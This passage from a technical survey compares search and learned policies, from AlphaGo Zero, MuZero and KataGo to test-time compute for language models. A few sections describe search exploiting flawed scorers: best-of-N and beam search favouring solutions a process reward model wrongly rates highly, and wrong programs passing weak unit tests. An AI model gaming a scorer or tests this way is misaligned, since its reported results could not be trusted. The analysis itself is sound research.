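The squared term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The logarithmic term is smallest when the network's probabilities $p$ match the search's $\pi$, and the last term discourages large weights. The updated network then guides new self-play games, whose searches supply new targets. In the first training run, the program used 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

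### Why search can improve on the policy

Let $q(a)$ be the true value of making move $a$ and then continuing with the present policy. A player who draws moves from the policy gets $\sum_a p(a)q(a)$ on average. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so

$$\max_a q(a) \ge \sum_a p(a)\,q(a).$$

Suppose two moves are worth 0.2 and 0.5, and the policy plays the weaker one 70% of the time. Its average value is 0.29, and always choosing the better move raises it to 0.5. According to the policy improvement argument, if search finds such improvements across many positions and the network learns them, the cycle of search and learning can repeat from a better policy.

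The argument assumes that the search values are accurate. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the move with the highest estimate may still be up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. An error of 0.02 does no harm in the example, but it can reverse the order of two moves worth 0.50 and 0.47. As a policy improves, its remaining mistakes tend to be between moves this close in value, so the value estimates have to improve as well. AlphaGo Zero trains its policy and value outputs on the same games.

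The search also has to examine the right moves. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1 and whose policy probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. The policy alone scores 0.2 on average. A search that has time to examine only two moves and takes the two most probable scores 0, which is worse than the policy alone, even though it values both moves correctly.

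Their remedy is to sample the moves to examine, without repeats, according to the policy's probabilities. In the example, the two moves examined then include the winning move 49% of the time, so a search that plays the better of the two scores 0.49 on average. The full method adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the policy's probabilities, and reuses them in the final choice. If the values are correct, the chosen move is on average at least as good as one drawn from the policy, however few moves the search examines.

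Danihelka and colleagues compared the two approaches using MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero that *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it had 16 or fewer simulations per move in training, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations on the full 19×19 board, ordinary MuZero did very well, and the Gumbel version matched or exceeded it. Ordinary MuZero therefore fails only when it has few simulations relative to the number of possible moves. The same shortage is likely when tree search is applied to problems that have far more possible next steps than Go and need a lot of computation for each simulation.

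### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Silver and colleagues ran a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and then rated the network both with and without its search. They used Elo ratings, in which a player rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

The programs that searched had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
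| AlphaGo Master, trained partly on human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |

The full system is rated 2,130 points above its own network. By the formula, the network alone would win about one game in 211,000. Nobody played nearly that many games, and ratings so far apart depend on results against opponents in between. The gap is best read as a sign that the two players were too unequal for a direct match to measure the difference.

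This is the cleanest measurement of what search adds during play, because the network is identical in both cases. But AlphaGo Zero's raw network began with random weights and learned its policy by imitating 40 days of search results, so much of its 3,055 points also came from search. It was 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui while searching on 176 GPUs. At that difference, the raw network, running once per move, would score 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

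Part of the 2,130-point gain came from knowledge the network had already learned. The raw player used only the policy output, while the search also used the value output at every new position. With a poor value estimate, the search would have gained less.

Silver and colleagues also varied the network while keeping the search method the same, and found that a better network improved a program that was already searching. They trained four networks on one fixed set of self-play games. Changing to a more modern architecture improved play by over 600 Elo, and combining the policy and value in a single network added around another 600. Some of the second gain came from faster computation, since every player had the same five seconds per move.

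Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style network from random weights in two and a half days, on eight GPUs that cost $43.20 to rent. To measure how the gain from search grows, he then rated the finished network at several search budgets in matches against the chess program Stockfish 13, whose own search was limited.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over previous row |
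|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred simulations provided half of the total gain, and the last 90,000 provided less than a tenth. The diminishing returns are clear, but the gain measured at each step is approximate. Each match had only 100 games, and at the two largest simulation counts the program explored several branches at once, which saves time but can weaken play slightly. Search made the network more than 1,400 points stronger, but a researcher who tried only 10,000 and 100,000 simulations might conclude that it mattered little.

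### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber described the same cycle in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), published the same year as the AlphaGo Zero paper, and called it expert iteration. A slow search is the expert, and a fast network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it. The trained network then guides the search, making it stronger. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides.

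Their first expert was MCTS with no network and no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. It estimated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game, and ran 10,000 such simulations for every move. Anthony and colleagues recorded its choices in 100,000 positions and trained one network to predict the move it chose and another to predict how it divided its visits among the moves. The two networks failed to predict the expert's top move about equally often, 47.0% and 47.7% of the time, but the one trained on visits was about 50 Elo stronger. The visit counts show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so training can focus on the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

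After training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, the network played without search against the expert that had taught it and won 87 of 162 games. A single run of the network was now about as strong as 10,000 simulations. By contrast, training a language model on written-out searches did very little to teach it to solve cryptarithms. Some of the difference may be because a Hex network can play well by judging a position approximately from the pattern of stones, whereas one wrong digit makes the solution to a cryptarithm wrong.

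Anthony and colleagues then put the network's policy into the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against plain MCTS, although running the network made it about half as fast. Plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original. Here a better first guess improved the search far more than doubling the simulations did. Repeating the cycle from random play eventually produced a program that beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program.

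A round can fail because search hardly improves on the network, which leaves the network little to learn. It can also fail because the network can't reproduce what the search found, so the improvement is lost when the next round begins. Anthony and colleagues describe the strength of the search as an upper limit on the strength of the next apprentice, so the cycle depends on search continuing to play better than the network.

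Learning from self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, can produce a stronger program than learning from human games. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on games by strong human players. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. A policy that imitates experts closely is therefore not necessarily the best first guess for winning.

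### Exchanging training for search

If a network can learn the results of search during training, a developer can choose how much computation to use for training and how much for search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training and played the snapshots against each other. In the range between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo.

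On the 9×9 board, he also varied the search during play, from 1 to 512 positions per move. For every tenfold increase in training, he could cut this search about fifteenfold without losing strength, down to a single position. All the models had searched 64 positions per move in training. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses the data, points out that a snapshot's rating therefore varied between search budgets only because of the search during play.

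Playing strength is therefore a poor measure of how good the first guess is. A well-trained network with almost no search and a less trained one with a large search can have the same rating. Which uses less compute overall depends on how often the system will be used. Suppose the original training takes as much compute as a million searched moves. Training ten times as long adds the equivalent of nine million more, but each move then needs only a fifteenth of the search, so the extra training reduces total compute if the system plays more than about 9.6 million moves.

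Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training. He thinks the exchange is nearly equal because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all the positions that might arise.

Jones also noticed a resemblance to repeated sampling. A player with twice the opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. The same happens if each player draws one random number for each unit of computation and the higher maximum wins. He says that this could be a coincidence.

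The exchange rate between training and search comes from one simple game on a small board, where perfect play limits how strong a player can become. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros that found a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. Their finding supports the 500-point slope more than it supports the exchange rate.

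### Search as a teacher and as a player

Search can help an agent learn during training and choose better moves afterwards. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) examined both uses by altering or removing parts of MuZero in a range of environments. In most of them, search helped mainly during training, by producing better targets for the policy and more informative experience to learn from. Simple, shallow search often worked as well as more complex search. In situations that differed from those in training, searching at test time improved results only slightly, and only if MuZero's model of the environment was very accurate.

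Search during play may have mattered more for AlphaGo Zero, which gained 2,130 points from it, because Go requires deep look-ahead. Many of the standard environments may not, as the researchers themselves suggest. AlphaGo Zero also had the exact rules, so its search always computed the correct position after a move. MuZero has to predict what an action will lead to, and its predictions are less reliable in unfamiliar situations. The study is good evidence that search can be valuable even when it is used only in training, but it doesn't show that search during play is generally unimportant.

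Braun found that better search results don't always make better training targets. He trained a system to give more simulations to positions where it predicted they would matter and fewer elsewhere. For about the same total computation, the search results came closer to those of a much deeper search, yet networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker than networks trained with a fixed budget. Many positions had received so few simulations that the search result barely differed from the network's existing policy, and Braun suggests that the network could learn little from such targets. This explanation is plausible, but others still need to test it because most of his experiments on individual components used a single training run.

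### Endgames with known answers

Ratings show which player is stronger but not whether a particular move was right. Tablebases give the result of perfect play for chess positions with few pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque (2021) used them to check the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. She counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, and tested only positions where such a mistake was possible.

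She compared a strong network with a weak one saved early in training, each with and without search. These are the totals for the six endgames with four pieces, which contain 20.6 million positions.

| Network | No search | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 mistakes (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) | 79,991 (0.4%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) | 89 (0.0004%) |

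Adding 1,600 simulations to the weak network removed 96% of its mistakes, and replacing it with the strong network, without search, removed 98%. Because either change alone removes nearly all the mistakes, whichever is made first accounts for nearly all of the total reduction.

Search and a stronger network reinforced each other. Search cut the weak network's mistakes by a factor of 26 and the strong network's by a factor of 535. The strong network probably made search more effective because its policy suggested better moves and its value estimates were more accurate. The weak network was somewhat smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

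Errors were more common with one more piece on the board. In a sample of about 830,000 positions with a king, queen and rook against a king and queen, the strong network made mistakes in 1.9% of positions without search and 0.03% with 1,600 simulations.

In a few positions, search replaced a correct first guess with a mistake. In one pawn endgame, the policy gave 35.6% to the winning pawn move and 34.8% to a king move that only drew. But the value output was higher for the position after the king move, at 0.15 compared with 0.11, and after 1,600 simulations the search chose the draw. When the search continued, it reached positions deeper in the winning line that the network rated as near-certain wins, after about 2,200 simulations, and by 2,700 it had switched to the winning move.

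Correcting the mistake could take far more search. In one position with five pieces, the program chose a winning move with up to 36 simulations, then preferred moves that only drew until it had run more than 80,000. Haque traced such failures to consistently wrong values across a whole branch of the tree. $U$ shrinks as visits accumulate, so the average value eventually determines the choice, and averaging many estimates doesn't remove an error they all share. These cases are rare, but they show that search can make the choice of move worse when the accuracy condition in the policy improvement argument fails.

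### Strong chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tests how well a network can learn to play chess without searching during the game. "Amortized" means that the developer does the planning computation during training, and the network reuses the result at every move. The researchers trained large transformers, the kind of network behind language models, and the networks played strongly without search.

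The main objection is that the training labels came from Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. The network distilled the results of a very large amount of search, much as the Hex apprentice did. So the result shows that a network can play strong chess without searching during play, but reaching that strength may still require search during training. Researchers have also found signs that chess networks do some look-ahead within a single run.

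A network distilled from a good player still benefits from further search. Braun trained smaller students to imitate his chess networks. One student with 1.33 million parameters trailed its teacher by 176 Elo when both ran 25 simulations, and by 258 when both ran 250. With 58 simulations to the teacher's 25, which took roughly the same computation, it trailed by only 38. In a later experiment, the final network led a student with about a thirteenth of its parameters by 417 Elo when both ran 10,000 simulations, and by 378 when both ran 100,000. Increasing search equally for both networks widened the stronger one's lead in the first comparison and left it roughly unchanged in the second, so it didn't make up for the student's weaker first guess in either.

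### Blind spots in KataGo

A program with a high rating can still have serious weaknesses. KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learns from games it plays against itself using search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. In its most successful attack, the opponent leads KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo evaluates the group as safe until it is too late to save it.

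The attack could still win when KataGo made ten million visits for each move, over 6,000 times the number of simulations per move that AlphaGo Zero used in training. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

Self-play didn't correct the error, probably because both sides had it. If neither player attacks such groups properly, a mistaken evaluation of them rarely loses a game, so training on the final results does little to correct the value output. Search during play then depends on the same faulty evaluation. It could reveal the danger by following the right moves all the way to the capture, but PUCT gives few visits to lines that the network rates as unpromising. Silver and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem in AlphaGo Zero, which came to understand ladders, long capturing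 sequences that human beginners learn early, only much later in its training.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained versions. The researchers adapted the original attacker, and the new one won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. The developer added positions from that attack too, and the researchers trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move.

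The later attackers won less often than the original had against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training had made the weakness harder to exploit. KataGo still had not learned to handle ring-shaped groups in general, though the researchers say these positions are easy for a human to play correctly. An average rating against ordinary opponents would not reveal the weakness, because those opponents rarely create such positions.

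### Known rules and exact outcomes

According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero started with the complete rules of Go, which specified the legal moves in every position, the position that would follow each move, and the winner at the end. Human scoring methods are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, so in training the program used scoring rules that give a result for any final position.

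Exact rules let a search explore thousands of imagined moves without drifting into positions that could not occur. MuZero searched without them, using an abstract model of its environment that it had learned (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The model has to capture only what matters for planning, such as the value of a situation and the likely good moves, and doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. MuZero was still superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, but it learned its model from a huge number of real games, in which the environment responded correctly to every move and supplied the true score.

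It is much harder to find equivalents of legal moves and a final score for an argument in ordinary language. No rule lists the legal next sentences, and a model can write a false one as easily as a true one. A program also can't score a finished history essay or business plan as it can a final board position. Formal proof shares both advantages of board games, which allowed AlphaProof to adapt AlphaZero's method. However, a proof has far more possible next lines than the maximum of 362 moves available at any turn in Go.

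Inexact outcomes can harm training even in chess. An earlier version of Braun's system searched late positions only shallowly and left them out of the main training data. The network became poor at finishing won games, and at the worst stage 27% to 32% of games reached the length limit without a result. The system then labeled every recorded position in those games with an estimate from a shallow search. Between 36% and 38% of new training examples had such a label. The poor labels made the network worse at finishing games, which led to more unfinished games and more poor labels.

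Play recovered after Braun restored full searches in the endgame, ran a fresh deep search to score unfinished games, and made several other changes. He made them all at about the same time, so he can't say how much each one contributed. A system that reasons about questions with no final score would have to rely on estimates like those for the unfinished games throughout its training.

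## Fixed language models given more attempts or tree search

Researchers can test search on a language model by keeping its weights fixed and changing only how it answers, much as Silver and colleagues did with AlphaGo Zero's network. Any gain then comes from the search and, if one is used, a separate model that scores the candidates. The first guess here is the answer from a single sample, given at the end of one chain of thought.

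### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest methods sample $N$ complete answers independently and differ only in how they pick one. Best-of-$N$ selection scores every answer and returns the highest-scoring one. Majority voting needs no scorer and returns the most common final answer. Researchers call it self-consistency when the samples are chains of thought. Weighted best-of-$N$ adds up the scores of samples that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

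The three methods can disagree about the same samples. Suppose six chains reach three different answers to a problem.

| Final answer | Scores of the chains that reach it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.4 |

Best-of-$N$ returns 12, a majority vote returns 15 and weighted best-of-$N$ returns 18.

In sequential revision, the model reads its earlier attempts before writing a new one, so the attempts are not independent. The new attempt may correct a mistake or make a right answer wrong.

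### Searching before an answer is finished

Beam search discards weak attempts partway through. It uses a process reward model, or PRM, which is a trained process verifier that scores each step. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, set a number of candidates $N$ and a branching factor $M$. With $N = 16$ and $M = 4$, the procedure is:

1. Sample 16 first steps.
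2. Score each one with the PRM and keep the best $N/M = 4$.
3. Sample four possible next steps from each of those, which gives 16 candidates again.
4. Repeat from the scoring stage until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed, then choose among them by weighted best-of-$N$.

Their lookahead search generates up to $k$ further steps from each candidate and uses the score at the end as the candidate's score. This should make the estimate more accurate, but each candidate takes $k+1$ times as much compute. They treat it as a form of MCTS without the random exploration.

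*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides a problem into "thoughts", such as one equation or one crossword entry. It prompts the same language model separately to propose thoughts and to judge partial solutions, so it needs no trained scorer. The breadth-first version keeps the $b$ best partial solutions after each step. The depth-first version follows the most promising line until it is complete or looks hopeless, then backs up and tries another.

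Tree search can need fewer samples than best-of-$N$ if the scores of partial solutions are informative, as *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out. If the scores aren't informative, the search may discard good attempts before they are finished.

### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is $(10-4)\times(13-9)$. In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games. The model wrote one equation per step, so a solution took three steps. After each step, it also estimated whether the remaining numbers could reach 24.

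| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree search keeping one partial solution | 45% |
| Tree search keeping five partial solutions | 74% |

The larger tree search generated about 5,500 tokens per game, fewer than the roughly 6,700 for the hundred chains, but it cost more ($0.74 compared with $0.47). It solved 74% of the games, whereas at least one of the hundred chains was correct in 49%, so no method of selecting among those chains could have matched the tree search.

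The game suits tree search unusually well. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation, and it is often easy to see whether two or three remaining numbers can make 24. Yao and colleagues chose tasks that they expected to need planning or search. A simple version of the method raised accuracy only from 86% to 90% on 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test.

They also tried using different models to propose and to judge the equations.

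| | GPT-3.5 judges | GPT-4 judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4 proposes | 64% | 74% |

With one chain of thought, GPT-3.5 solved 3% of games and GPT-4 solved 4%. Tree search raised these scores to 19% and 74%. Most of the resulting gap came from the proposals. This supports the commenter's view in the 2023 disagreement that the quality of the model's own thinking matters most, though testing single chains would not have revealed the difference between these models. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because GPT-3.5 needed three examples in its proposal prompt instead of one.

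Poor judgement of partial solutions did more harm in small crosswords. Tree search raised the share of correct words from 15.6% to 60% and solved four of 20 puzzles. It would have solved seven if it had always returned the best grid it visited. GPT-4 also abandoned correct branches because it failed to recognise some rare words, such as "agend".

### Up to ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used no tree at all. They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem and measured coverage. To estimate pass@k reliably, they drew $n$ samples for each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random $k$ of the $n$ would include at least one of them:

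$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

For example, 20 correct samples out of 10,000 give a pass@100 of 18%. They then averaged this figure over the problems in each test.

| Model | Test | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite, real software bugs | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
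| Pythia-160M | MATH, school competition problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43%, so a weaker model with 250 attempts overtook it.

Coverage often followed a simple curve,

$$\text{coverage} \approx \exp(a k^b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to each model and test. Fitting the curve to the two SWE-bench Lite figures above gives $a \approx -1.84$ and $b \approx -0.21$. It then predicts 27% for five samples, and Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. It also predicts that 90% coverage would take close to 900,000 samples. That is a long extrapolation from two points, but it shows how expensive the later gains become.

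If every problem had the same chance of success per sample, coverage would climb from about 10% to nearly 100% within a hundredfold increase in samples. When the climb is spread over several powers of ten, the model's chance of success per sample must be thousands of times lower on some problems than on others. It may never solve some problems, however many samples it draws. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, possibly because they had seen little code in training.

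High coverage can also include lucky guesses, since grading on MATH and GSM8K checks only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found valid reasoning in over 90%. They did not check the reasoning of Pythia-160M on MATH, where 10,000 attempts by such a small model may well hit some short numerical answers by chance.

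Whether a developer should take more samples or use a stronger model depended on the task. With equal computation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH, GSM8K and a set of Lean problems, but the larger model was nearly always the better choice on CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

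### Coverage without selection

On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% (126 problems) with 10,000. Without a reliable checker, the extra samples barely helped. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote, best-of-$N$ with a reward model, and a vote weighted by that model's scores. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% (53 problems).

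All three methods stopped improving at around 100 samples. A vote can't benefit from a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples. The reward model could in principle have picked out such answers, but it did not do so reliably, even though it ranked highly on a standard test of reward models.

Unit tests can check programming solutions automatically, but they can accept wrong code and reject correct code. For 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code, though excluding those problems changed the findings little. On CodeContests, the tests rejected solutions listed as correct for 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues checked.

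Wrong programs that pass are more damaging, because they end the search with a bad answer. Stroebl and colleagues sampled programs for two sets of short coding tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and ran those that passed the original unit tests against much more thorough ones. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Several models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

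Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code that passes because the tests have gaps. But the formula for an imperfect verifier predicts some of this pattern even if every wrong program is equally likely to pass. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests should reduce it.

The best number of samples was low in these tests, even with no penalty for computation, because each wrong program was penalized. If the penalty for a bug exceeded the value of a correct program, some weak models did best by making no attempt. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones. For example, they followed the requested naming conventions less closely.

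### Choosing the method by difficulty

Snell and colleagues asked which method makes the best use of a fixed amount of test-time compute. They tested PaLM 2-S\*, a Google model, on 500 MATH questions. They estimated its pass@1 on each question from 2,048 samples and used these estimates to divide the questions into five groups of increasing difficulty.

They trained their PRM on the model's own attempts. They sampled several continuations from each step of a solution and counted how often these reached the right answer, so the PRM's score estimated this particular model's chance of success from that step. They had first trained a PRM on human labels for GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-$N$ could easily exploit it, probably because PaLM's solutions differed from GPT-4's. A scorer trained on one model's solutions may therefore be unreliable for another model.

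With small budgets, beam search did much better than best-of-$N$. As the budget approached 256 samples, it lost this lead and often fell behind. Lookahead search usually did worst at equal cost. The average hid large differences between questions:

- On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew.
- On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-$N$.
- On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

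The best way to use revisions also depended on difficulty. The model did best on easy questions when it used its whole budget on one sequence of revisions, since its first attempt was often nearly right, while harder questions called for a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. The model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the system had to choose an answer from the whole sequence instead of taking the last one.

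Choosing the best method for each difficulty group matched or nearly matched best-of-$N$ with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example with 16 samples instead of 64. This figure excludes the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less computation.

For their revision experiments, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the policy, PaLM, on wrong answers followed by right ones, because earlier work had found that prompting alone rarely makes a model correct its reasoning. For beam search, they left the policy unchanged but added a trained process reward model (PRM).

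They also compared search with a model about 14 times larger that wrote one answer. Training computation is roughly proportional to six times the number of parameters multiplied by the training tokens, and computation during use to two times the parameters multiplied by the tokens generated. If the larger model has $m$ times as many parameters, and $R$ is the ratio of tokens generated in use to tokens in training, the smaller model can match its total computation by multiplying its own inference by

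$$m + \frac{3(m-1)}{R}.$$

With $m = 14$, this allows about 258 times as much inference when $R = 0.16$, but only 16 times as much when $R = 22$, so a heavily used model has much less compute available for search per question. The smaller model with search did better on easy and medium questions when $R$ was low, while the larger model did better on hard questions or when $R$ was high. Search could make up for a model's smaller size only where the model already had a reasonable chance of success, as the commenter in 2023 would have expected.

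### When search exploits the scorer

Snell and colleagues think beam search declines on easy questions because a stronger search is better at finding the PRM's remaining errors. The PRM should judge these questions well, but it gave high scores to some solutions that ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and to others that had only one or two steps.

A small calculation shows how this can happen even with plain best-of-$N$. Suppose 30% of samples are right. Another 1% are wrong in a way that the scorer rates above any right answer, and it correctly ranks all other wrong answers below the right ones. Best-of-$N$ succeeds if the samples include a right answer and none of the misleading ones, so its accuracy is

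$$0.99^N - 0.69^N.$$

Accuracy rises from 30% with one sample to a peak of 88% with ten, then falls to 37% with 100 and almost zero with 1,000. An accept-or-reject verifier only limits how high accuracy can go, but picking the top-ranked answer can become steadily less accurate as samples are added, because each new sample may be a misleading answer that ranks above every correct one.

The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which search with a weak scorer became less accurate as its budget grew. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends MCTS only when the reward model is at least 90% accurate. It also lists a version of best-of-$N$ that favours typical answers as well as high-scoring ones. This version would remove many of the misleading answers in the calculation, but it could also remove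 the rare correct answers that very large samples add.

### Equal budgets and reasoning models

A tree search that beats one chain of thought may owe its advantage simply to the extra computation. Wei and colleagues report that MCTS methods in mathematics and programming often gain 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single answer from its most probable tokens. A fair test would give plain sampling the same budget. They propose counting the cost as

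$$C \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}},$$

where $P$ is a model's number of parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens it processes, and $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the cost of outside checks such as unit tests. If a scorer is as large as the policy and reads every token once, scoring 100 answers costs about as much as generating 100 more. Best-of-100 should then compete against a vote over 200 samples.

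Later work supports Snell and colleagues' conclusion that no method is best everywhere. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies on eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, including reasoning models, using over 30 billion generated tokens. The best strategy depended on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. For a given type of model, results with the best strategy for each budget kept improving as the budget grew, though individual strategies did not necessarily improve.

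*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise found that the best strategy varied with the policy, the PRM and the difficulty. With a well-chosen strategy, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. But the PRM added knowledge that the small models may have lacked, and both tests consist of competition mathematics with short answers. The results don't show that the same small models could match larger ones on tasks without a good scorer.

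AlphaZero-style tree search can also fail to improve as its token budget grows. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem by combining Gumbel sampling, which Danihelka and colleagues used in games, with Sequential Halving, which tests candidates in rounds and drops the weaker half after each round.

It remains uncertain whether tree search beats plain sampling on reasoning models when both use the same amount of compute. The 2023 result on the Game of 24 is weak evidence that it does, because GPT-4's chains there could not recover from a bad first equation. Models trained to reason at length often back up and try alternatives within a single chain, so an external tree may help them less. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons do show that developers can't assume a more elaborate search will use compute more effectively.

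### A language model that searches in chess

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tested language-model search in games, where the rules and results are exact. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model with the Gemini architecture entirely on text records of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. The model lists the legal moves in a given position with an estimated value for each, and it can write the position that follows a move.

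In the external search, a separate program ran MCTS and called the model at every position. For chess, the model supplied the legal moves, the new positions and the results, so the search needed no game engine. The model predicted the new position correctly in virtually all the ordinary chess puzzles tested and in 99.6% of random boards unlike those in real games.

| Simulations per move | Chess Elo |
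|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

The weights were the same in every row, so the 286-point gain came from search. The ratings are approximate because the researchers tied them to Stockfish's fast-game ratings, although their own program was too slow to play at that speed. Braun's network gained about 800 points from its first hundred simulations, while this model gained 65. One likely reason is that this model's first guess already compared the values of all the legal moves, which it had learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

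For internal search, Schultz and colleagues fine-tuned the model on search trees written as text, so that it could explore moves and replies within one response, without a controlling program. In one example, it first preferred a move to d6, then explored further and found that a capture on g6 was the only winning move. The fine-tuned model played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree, and it produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of test positions.

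Training on written-out searches worked for chess, although it had failed for cryptarithms. The chess model had far more specialised training and could already estimate how good a position was, so even a small search tree was useful.

### Why branching is harder in language

Language has no list of legal next sentences, so a search can consider only what the policy proposes. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, conclude that exhaustive search is infeasible in such a space.

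The designer must also decide how long each step, or "thought", should be. Yao and colleagues recommend thoughts short enough for the model to produce varied candidates but long enough for it to judge their promise. One token is usually too little to evaluate, and a whole book is too much to generate well. Shorter steps allow more control over the search but make the tree larger and require more computation.

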